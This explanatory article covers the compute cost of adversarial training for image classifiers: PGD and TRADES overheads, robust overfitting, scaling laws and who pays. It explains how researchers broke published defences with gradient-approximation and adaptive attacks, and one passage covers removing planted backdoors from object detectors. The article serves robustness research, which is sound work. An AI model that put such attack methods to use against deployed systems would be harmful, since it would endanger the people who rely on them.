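# The computational cost of adversarial defences for deep neural networks, and who bears it

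## What is an adversarial defence, and what counts as its cost?

An adversarial defence is a way of training or running a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to its input do not cause it to make mistakes. Most of the research, and most measurements of computational cost, concern image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. These classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters using labelled examples.

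An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which starts with a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers shifted every pixel value up or down by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

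Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient to find the direction in which changing each pixel would increase the network's error, then moved the pixel that way. Each shift has almost no effect alone, but an image has many pixels and the effects add up. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, shifting each input by ε can change the output by ε*mn*. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. The attack can also work without direct access to the image file. In an example OpenAI published, a classifier given a phone photograph of a printed adversarial image labels a washer as a safe.

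### Threat models and the two accuracies

No defence can hold against every possible change, since an attacker with enough freedom could paint a real gibbon over the panda. Claims of robustness therefore come with a threat model, the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the allowed inputs as all valid *z* with *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ ε, where *x* is the original, *d* measures distance and ε is the limit. On CIFAR-10, the field's main test bed, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is that no pixel value may change by more than 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. This is called an ℓ∞ limit. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, it is usually 4/255. An ℓ2 limit bounds the overall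 size of the change across all pixels. Most of this work also assumes a "white-box" attacker, who has a copy of the network and can compute its gradients.

These limits are conventions that make defences comparable, but a network trained to withstand one sort of change may do poorly against another. Any cost given for robustness therefore applies only within a stated threat model.

Two percentages then describe a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack within the threat model. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on the worst change an attacker could find. A tester who fails to find a successful attack has not shown that none exists, so every measured robust accuracy is at best an upper bound. The common test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that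 Croce and Hein assembled, which counts an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has stood up best is adversarial training: training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues already did this in a simple form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the mathematical statement that later work has kept:

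$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In this formula, *x* is an input and *y* is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ from 𝒮, the set of changes the threat model allows. *L* is the loss, a number that is large when the network with parameters θ gets the altered input wrong. "Max" selects the allowed change that makes the loss largest. The 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and "min" is the training, which searches for parameters that make the average small. Ordinary training solves the same problem without the "max".

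Nobody has a formula for that inner maximum in a deep network, so an attack approximates it. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point inside the allowed range. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves every pixel a fixed small amount in the direction that increases the loss, and brings any pixel that has crossed the limit back to it. On CIFAR-10 they took seven such steps per image before training the network on the result. Because the network changes as it learns, they had to run the attack again each time an image was reused.

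In a forward pass, the network turns an input into an output. In a backward pass, the computer works back from the loss through the layers to compute gradients, either for the parameters (to learn) or for the pixels (to attack). Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a forward pass through many kinds of layer takes about two FLOPs per parameter. Epoch AI estimates that a typical backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass. Each attack step needs both passes, so a training iteration with the ten-step attack now common on CIFAR-10 takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

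With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. After adversarial training, which required extra computation, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Croce and Hein later tested a published version of the model with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The defence failed on more than half the images, but it performed roughly as Mądry and colleagues had reported, which turned out to be rare in this field.

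### The other families, and why so many cheap defences failed

Certified methods guarantee mathematically that no change within the threat model can alter the model's answer. One type, randomised smoothing, does this by adding random noise to the input. Other defences clean, transform or screen each input before it reaches the classifier, often without retraining the classifier. Filters around a language model are separate classifiers that try to detect harmful requests or answers.

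The terms above fit language models poorly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always let the attacker type anything, and that whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Text therefore has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on changes to image pixels, and language models have no robust accuracy in the strict sense.

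With images, the obvious way to save money is to leave the expensive classifier unchanged and process its input first, for example by removing noise. Many published defences did this or something similar, and they looked strong against the standard attacks of their day. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference, all presented as resistant to a white-box attacker but without a proof. Seven owed their apparent strength to what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. A standard attack follows the gradient to find adversarial examples. If the defence contains a step that is random or has no usable gradient, the attack fails even though the adversarial examples still exist.

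The repairs were simple. Where a defence used a preprocessing step whose output closely resembled its input, Athalye and colleagues ran the step normally on the forward pass and treated it as doing nothing on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations. Against random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy.

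In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen recently published defences whose developers had tried to test them with attacks tailored to the defence. The same year, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models. Thirteen lost more than ten percentage points of their reported robust accuracy, and eight of those lost more than thirty. One model for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64% to zero.

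A defence that needs more computation is not necessarily more robust. Croce and Hein found one defence so slow to run that they tested it on only 1,000 images, and they measured its robust accuracy at 26.3%, down from the reported 52.8%. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single working attack is enough to break a defence, while defending it means showing that no attack works. It makes sense to compare how much computation two defences need only after testing both against the same strong attacks.

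### Five kinds of cost

*Training compute* is the most visible cost, and the developer incurs it once per model. It is usually reported as an overhead, meaning the compute used to train the defended model as a multiple of the compute used to train the same model undefended. The absolute figures can be surprisingly large for small tasks. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²¹ FLOPs to train their best CIFAR-10 model, which sorts thumbnail images into ten classes.

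*Compute per query* is the compute used each time someone queries the model. It rises if the defence does extra work on each input or needs a larger network. To some extent, a developer can trade it against training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that a network half the most compute-efficient size can match the original's performance if it trains for longer, using about 10% more training compute in total. Whoever runs the smaller network then uses roughly half as much compute per query. This trade-off affects who bears the cost, because the same robustness can require more compute from the trainer and less from the operator, or the reverse.

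*Extra data* is easy to overlook. CIFAR-10 supplies 50,000 training images, but the best model from Bartoldson and colleagues learned from 300 million different synthetic images. Other neural networks generated those images, and someone had to train and run these networks first.

Testing a defended model takes far more computation than testing an ordinary one, because measuring robust accuracy requires an attack on every test image. AutoAttack includes three gradient-based attacks of 100 iterations per run, and it repeats two of them for nine different wrong classes. A fourth attack queries the model up to 5,000 times. An image that withstands every attack therefore requires 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further forward passes, while an ordinary accuracy test needs one forward pass per image. For defences with a random component, each step of the main attack averages 20 gradient computations.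 Even so, Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate a proper adaptive attack, so testing also requires skilled labour.

*Lost clean accuracy* is a cost that no FLOP count captures. It falls on every use of the model, including the great majority that no one attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. The size of the loss depends heavily on the comparison:

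| Test and threat model | Average gap to an ordinary model of the same architecture | Average gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |

The same-architecture column is the better estimate of what adversarial training itself does, but Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published work instead of retraining them, so it also reflects some differences in training recipe. The other column is closer to a buyer's choice, since someone who doesn't care about attacks can pick any model on the market. Averages over all published models also understate what the best defences achieve. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard,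 whose newest entries date from 2024, has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, about six points below the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model. Bunzel notes that a company might accept a two-point loss as insurance against attacks but find a ten-point loss unusable.

### The parties

In a self-driving taxi service, these costs might fall on five parties. The provider trains a foundation model, in this case a large vision model trained on broad data, and supplies it to other companies. The downstream developer is a second firm that adapts the model to recognise road signs and pedestrians. The operator is the taxi company, which runs the adapted model in its cars and pays for the computation on every camera frame. The user is the passenger, who may pay for the defence through the fare, or ride in a car that brakes for no reason because the defended model has lower clean accuracy.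 A third party, such as a pedestrian who steps into the road, has not bought or agreed to anything, but may be hurt if a company upstream saved money on the defence and an attacker exploits the resulting weakness.

Costs can move along this chain. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) notes that developers must generally pay for adversarial training anew for each task, and suggests that a large provider could instead pay once for a robust foundation model and recover the money through licences. A company can also be both developer and operator, like a carmaker that trains its own network and runs its own fleet. Such a carmaker can pass its costs on only to its passengers.

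## Why does adversarial training cost several times as much as ordinary training?

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) runs a complete attack before every update to the network's parameters. With ten attack steps, this takes roughly eight or nine times as much arithmetic as ordinary training. In published comparisons on image classifiers, it takes from about four to more than twenty times as long, partly because the runs differ in other ways besides the attack.

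### One training step

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10: batches of 128 images, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and ten attack steps of 2/255 each. For every batch, the computer does the following:

1. It adds a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 to every pixel value. This is the random start.
2. It takes one attack step: a forward and a backward pass give the gradient for the pixels, every pixel value moves by 2/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and any value that has crossed the limit goes back to it. This last part is the projection.
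3. It takes nine more attack steps.
4. It runs the finished adversarial examples forward again, works backward to get the gradient with respect to the parameters, and updates the parameters.

In symbols, the computer applies the first line below *K* times and the second line once:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

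$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here α is the size of an attack step, ε is the limit, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the 50,000 training images, which comes to about 78,000 updates and 780,000 attack steps. Extra processors can split up the images in a batch, but they can't run the ten attack steps at the same time, because each step starts where the last one ended.

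Ten steps is a compromise, because a much longer attack adds little during training and a much shorter one can fail badly. When Mądry and colleagues repeatedly attacked single images, the loss climbed quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps. The attack ended at nearly the same loss from each of 100,000 random starts around the same image. Networks that they trained at this perturbation limit with a single large step learned to resist that one attack but had no robustness against PGD, although later researchers found ways to make one-step training work.

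Updating the parameters on adversarial examples takes the same amount of computation as updating them on ordinary images, so all the extra computation goes into making the examples. Changing the parameters also changes the worst adversarial example, but the computer doesn't trace that effect back through all ten attack steps. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, it can treat the worst-case example as a fixed input and take the gradient there. Deep networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds the worst case only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues used the shortcut anyway and found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

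### Why developers can't make the examples once and store them

Training changes the parameters at every update, so adversarial examples go out of date. Mądry and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing their finished CIFAR-10 network on seven-step adversarial examples made against different networks:

| Network that the attack targeted | Accuracy of the finished network |
|---|---|
| The finished network itself | 50.0% |
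| A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| No attack | 87.3% |

In the table, adversarial examples made against an ordinary network were barely harder for the robust network than unaltered photographs. If a developer attacked an ordinary network once and stored the results, then by the end of training the new network would be learning from images that no longer challenged it much. A real attacker would compute new examples against its final parameters. The table shows how much weaker an attack becomes when it is made against a different network, although it covers test images and doesn't directly test training on stored examples.

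Old parameters can be the better target in a related task, removing backdoors, which are hidden misbehaviours that someone has planted in a model and can trigger with a chosen pattern. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) used adversarial examples for this in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. For two of their three object detectors, attacking the original parameters worked better than attacking the updated ones. That makes sense, because the weakness they wanted to find was in the original model, whereas a developer who wants robustness has to worry about weaknesses in the final one.

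### Counting the passes

If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, the backward pass in ordinary training takes two, because each layer computes both the gradient to pass to the layer before it and the gradient for its own parameters. An ordinary update therefore takes three units.

An attack leaves the parameters alone, so it can skip the second job. Its backward pass costs one unit and a whole attack step costs two. With *K* attack steps before each update, the training overhead is

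$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

This gives about 5.7 for the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used, and about 7.7 for ten.

Many developers use a variant called TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It trains the network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

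where *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's answer changes under attack. Developers use λ to choose between the two accuracies. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 took robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. The computation is the same at either setting, so a developer who settles for less robustness in this way saves nothing.

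TRADES uses both the unaltered and the attacked images in the update, which doubles the update's computation from three units to six. The overhead becomes (2*K* + 6)/3, or about 8.7 for ten steps. Bartoldson and colleagues, who also used TRADES with ten steps, get a factor of nine because they count 27 units: 20 for the attack steps, six for the update, and one for an extra forward pass on the unaltered images, which gives the original answers that the attack pushes the network away from. They point out that better code could reuse those answers in the update and save a pass. The extra pass accounts for the difference between 8.7 and 9, and takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in a training run of 10²¹.

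A cruder rule is common in the literature. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) treats an attack step as taking about as much computation as a full update, so training with *K* attack steps takes *K* + 1 times as much as ordinary training, or 11 times for ten steps. This is correct for a program that computes the parameter gradients at every attack step and discards them. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) leaves out the update itself and puts the slowdown at *K* times.

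The timings that Shafahi and colleagues published make it possible to check these rules:

| Training run | (2*K* + 3)/3 | *K* + 1 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two steps | 2.3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, seven steps | 5.7 | 8 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, seven steps | 5.7 | 8 | 6.9 |

The CIFAR-100 runs are the better test, because Shafahi and colleagues trained those models themselves, while the seven-step CIFAR-10 model was the published one from Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training took 811 minutes, two-step training 2,053 and seven-step training 5,157. Going from two steps to seven added about 621 minutes per step, or 0.77 of an ordinary training run. The finer count gives 0.67 and the cruder rule gives 1. Subtracting the time for two steps from the two-step run leaves almost exactly the 811 minutes that ordinary training took. Training time therefore grows linearly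 with the number of steps, and each step takes slightly longer than its arithmetic alone would suggest.

### Why measured overheads differ so much

Shafahi and colleagues estimate that adversarial training generally takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, depending on the number of attack steps. The upper end of that range is a serious obstacle on large datasets. They report that one earlier group needed 53 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet and another needed 128, far more than most organisations had.

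The share of time spent on the attack also fits the simple count. Dunnett and colleagues timed each part of their training on an H100, a fast data-centre GPU, and found that generating the adversarial examples took between 86% and 99% of the time for each batch. The count gives 95% for the 30 attack steps they used, and 87% for ten. Their set-up raises the share somewhat because they left the main body of each detector unchanged. The update could skip that part in the backward pass, while every attack step had to go through it to reach the pixels. The extra terms they added to the loss took less than 0.2% of the time, so a more complicated loss formula adds almost no time unless it requires more passes through the network.

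Kandakatla's *The Trust Tax of Privacy and Robustness* reports a lower overhead than the arithmetic predicts. Kandakatla trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 using one V100, an older GPU. Adversarial training with ten steps took 4.07 times as much time and energy as ordinary training, whereas the count gave 7.7. Kandakatla argues that iterative attacks make poor use of the GPU's specialised circuits, but that would raise the overhead, so it doesn't explain the lower figure.

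A more likely explanation is that the ordinary run spent much of its time on work outside the network, such as loading and preparing images. The computer does this work once per batch, however many attack steps follow. If it took as long as 3.5 forward passes, the multiple would be (23 + 3.5)/(3 + 3.5), or about 4.1. In that case the multiple is low because the baseline was slow, and a developer with a well-tuned data pipeline should expect one closer to eight. The energy figure can't confirm or rule out this explanation, since Kandakatla sampled power only once per training step and could easily have missed idle time between batches.

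Kandakatla also reports an overhead of about 1.0, meaning almost no extra training time, for the sentiment classifier DistilBERT, and suggests that the model was so small that data loading and other fixed steps took up most of the time. DistilBERT has 66.4 million parameters, about six times as many as the ResNet-18, so it's hard to see how ten extra passes forward and back through it could take no noticeable time. This result shouldn't be taken as evidence that making text models robust requires no extra compute.

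At the other extreme, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) state in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* that ordinary training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes one hour on a V100 and adversarial training can take more than 20. They cite Rice and colleagues for this, but that paper gives no running times and its experiments used a different GPU. Even if both times are right, ten attack steps would explain a factor of only about eight. The rest would have to come from other differences between the runs, such as more epochs or slower arithmetic.

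Training time can vary widely even when the number of attack steps is the same. Mądry and colleagues' seven-step training took 4,966 minutes, while Wong and colleagues trained a different network, also with seven steps, in 69 minutes. Wong and colleagues used a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer epochs, and did part of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers, which GPUs process faster. Their model was also more robust, with 50.7% accuracy under attack compared with 45.8%, even though they tested it with a stronger attack. Its accuracy on unmodified inputs was lower, at 82.5% compared with 87.3%.

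But the same techniques also speed up ordinary training, so the relative overhead stays roughly the same even though robust models take far fewer hours and much less electricity to train. Comparing a modern ordinary run with an old adversarial one will exaggerate that overhead. Using the same network, schedule and hardware for both runs avoids this.

### Training for too long

Developers of ordinary networks usually train for as long as they can afford, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving. Adversarial training behaves differently. Rice and colleagues found that after a certain point, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting attacks on new ones. They call this robust overfitting, and it appeared on all four image datasets they tried:

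| Dataset (ℓ∞ limit) | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers (8/255) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate. The network then became less robust over the remaining epochs, nearly half of the 200, each of which took almost eight times the usual computation. A developer who tracked only clean accuracy would have missed the problem, because the error on unaltered images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

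The remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the training images, attacked them at intervals during training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. Their ResNet-18 had a robust error of 46.9% on the test images, against 46.7% for the best version they could have picked using the test results. Attacking 1,000 images after every epoch adds about 2% to the computation, and stopping soon after epoch 100 saves nearly half of the computation.

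Early stopping also weakens the case for some methods that need more computation. TRADES had seemed a clear advance on plain PGD training, with a reported robust error of 43.4%, but its published code already stopped early, at 76 epochs, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same type of network under the same 20-step attack, and by the count above it needs about 12% less computation per update. TRADES is still widely used. Bartoldson and colleagues chose it for their record-setting models, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, includes it with a ten-step attack among its baselines.

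Rice and colleagues also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large parameters and training on images with patches masked out. Only adding data did significantly better than early stopping. When they added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the ResNet-18's robust error fell to 40.2%. Each epoch then took twice as much computation, and robust error varied by almost ten percentage points late in training, so they still had to pick the best version of the model.

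Bartoldson and colleagues went much further and generated so many synthetic images that the network trained on almost every one only once. This gives the network little opportunity to overfit to particular images, but it also means that stopping early no longer saves computation. The longest runs in their study of how robustness grows with scale used 100 million images, equivalent to 2,000 epochs of CIFAR-10.

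## How does the cost grow with the model, the data and the robustness wanted?

The compute needed for adversarial training is proportional to the network's size multiplied by the number of images it trains on. Robust accuracy grows much more slowly, so each extra percentage point takes more compute than the one before. The most detailed measurements come from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained more than 230 combinations of network and dataset on CIFAR-10. They fitted scaling laws to the results, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, its data and its training compute.

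### The compute for one training run

This rule matched the compute of all their runs to within 1%:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \times N \times D$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of images the network trains on, counting repeats. Take a network with 267 million parameters, the size of the WideResNet-70-16 that several record-setting groups have used, and train it on 100 million images:

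$$7822 \times (2.67 \times 10^{8}) \times 10^{8} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

Doubling either the network or the number of images doubles this. Doubling both quadruples it, to about 8.4 × 10²⁰.

The equivalent rule for ordinary training of language models is 6*ND*, where *D* is the number of words or parts of words, so the multiplier here is about 1,300 times larger. The ten-step attack accounts for a factor of nine, and the type of network accounts for the remaining factor of about 145. WideResNets apply the same parameters at many positions across an image, so a forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter, compared with two for a language model. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports 77.6 billion FLOPs for a forward pass through a WideResNet-70-16, which gives almost the same number per parameter.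 A different kind of network or a shorter attack would need a different multiplier.

### What the extra compute buys

To find out how robustness depends on *N* and *D*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from three diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Varying the model and the number of steps produced seven collections of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is zero for a perfect match. The collections' scores ranged from 1.65 (best) to 35.5 (worst).

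The formula they fitted to the results can be written as:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

*L* is the TRADES loss on test images, which combines performance with and without an attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. The third is a minimum loss that a larger network or more images cannot reduce, although better images can. The fitted values are *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, *E* = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. The ε here is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the limit on pixel changes. The formula predicted the losses well for two image collections that the researchers had left out of the fit.

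Improving robustness takes a lot of compute because the exponents α and β are small. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the first term by only about 15%, and doubling the number of images cuts the second by about the same percentage. As compute increases, the loss is lowest if *N* and *D* grow at nearly the same rate, so a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both. Even with this split, halving the part of the loss that compute can remove takes about 370 times as much compute.

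Bartoldson and colleagues also found that a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496*L*, converts the loss to robust accuracy with little error. Putting their constants through both formulas gives these predictions for CIFAR-10:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best available synthetic images (FID 1.65) | Hypothetical perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
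| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

These accuracies are for a 40-step attack, which takes much less compute than AutoAttack and usually gives accuracies about one point higher. With the available images, increasing training compute from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOPs adds between four and five points of accuracy, and the next hundredfold increase adds between two and three. Perfect images would add about as much accuracy as going from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOPs, so part of the computation needed for robustness could shift to whoever trains the image generator.

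The formulas were useful in practice. The previous record was 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, set by a network with 267 million parameters. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.6%. It also needs less than a third of the compute per query, which benefits the operator.

The best model had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. By the rule above, training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly 1/28 of what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for Llama 7B, a general-purpose language model from Meta. The model reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The formulas predict 73.7% for a model of this size under the 40-step attack, which is easier than AutoAttack, so the model did slightly better than expected, perhaps because one in eight training images was a real CIFAR-10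 photograph.

### The plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with perfect training images. 25,000 H100 GPUs would need around 3,000 years to do that much computation.

This estimate is very uncertain. The largest run in the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of four billion. The curve is also almost flat there, rising only three percentage points between 10²⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOPs. A small error in the fitted floor would therefore change the estimate by several powers of ten, or make human performance unattainable with any amount of compute.

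Whether the loss is predicted to plateau depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has no floor. For one of their best image collections, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, while the formula with a floor gives a minimum loss of 0.56 on those images. They describe the results of their different methods as similar, which is true for choosing a network size at today's compute budgets but not for the long-run limit. Feasible training runs can't easily settle which limit is right.

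A small study of people doing the same task gives separate evidence for a limit. AutoAttack fooled the best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team tried to label the attacked versions of those images and were right on about 64% of them. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.5%.

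People get some of these images wrong because the attack has changed what the picture shows. The threat model assumes that changing each pixel by up to 8/255 leaves the content intact, but this is sometimes false for images only 32 pixels wide. Patterns that mean nothing to a person can fool an ordinary network, as with the panda, but they don't work on a robust one, so a successful attack has to change the edges, textures and colours that people also rely on. In one case, the attack made a picture of a horse look like a dog, but the test still counts "horse" as the only correct answer.

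Bartoldson and colleagues classed an attacked image as valid if at least one of its four labellers was correct with high confidence, or if at least two were correct. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

The close match between 90.5% for people and a predicted plateau of 90% may be partly luck. Only three people, all colleagues, labelled the images, which came from attacks on one particular network and included some that people found hard to label even before the attack. Still, the study does show that 100% is the wrong target on this benchmark. A developer who kept paying for compute to reach it would eventually be training the network to repeat labels that no longer describe the pictures.

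### More compute without enough data

Debenedetti and colleagues found even weaker returns. They adversarially trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, using more than 10,000 GPU hours, and varied the network size, the number of attack steps, the loss and the number of epochs. Some of the models also learned from a million synthetic images. They then took the best AutoAttack result at each level of compute and fitted a curve to it:

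$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

With that exponent, ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Carbon emissions rose with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase in compute would produce about nine times the emissions. Debenedetti and colleagues note that ordinary training gains much more from extra compute, but they take this from earlier work and didn't train undefended models for comparison.

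The formula from Bartoldson and colleagues gives a gain of about 2.4 points for a tenfold increase in compute from 10²¹ FLOPs, which is still small but larger than the gain Debenedetti and colleagues found. The difference is most likely due to data. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic images, so their extra compute went into larger networks, longer attacks and repeated passes over the same images. Their own returns improved when they added the synthetic images.

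Their exponent is also a rough estimate, because they ran each configuration only once. Their best model reached 60.1%. When they tried to reproduce a published model reported at 63.6%, they got 59.9% and couldn't explain the gap. Repeating the runs would have taken a lot of compute, since one of the largest took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs.

The RobustBench leaderboard also shows how much data matters, because different groups have trained the same network, WideResNet-70-16, with different numbers of extra images:

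| Year | Extra CIFAR-10 training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 70.7% |

The training recipes also changed, so the images don't explain all of the improvement. Still, the 2023 model did better with half as many images as one of the 2021 models, which fits the scaling law's finding that image quality matters. The need for so much data is also consistent with theoretical results on how many examples robust learning requires.

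Extra images increase only the compute used in training, while a larger network also needs more compute for every query. In 2021, one group trained a WideResNet-28-10 and a WideResNet-70-16 with 100 million synthetic images, and RobustBench lists their robust accuracy at 63.4% and 66.1%. Debenedetti and colleagues count 10.5 billion FLOPs for a forward pass in the smaller network and 77.6 billion in the larger. The operator would need more than seven times as much compute per query to gain 2.7 percentage points.

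Generating the images also takes compute. Debenedetti and colleagues left it out of their totals because they considered it negligible next to training, and because many runs can share the same images. That is reasonable for a million shared images, but less clearly so for a developer who generates 300 million images for one model and uses each of them once or twice.

Training on more ordinary data does little to improve robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models whose training datasets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Most of the models were trained without an adversarial defence. The paper measured the attack success rate, which is how often an altered image fooled a model that had classified the original correctly. This rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times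 as much training data and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters.

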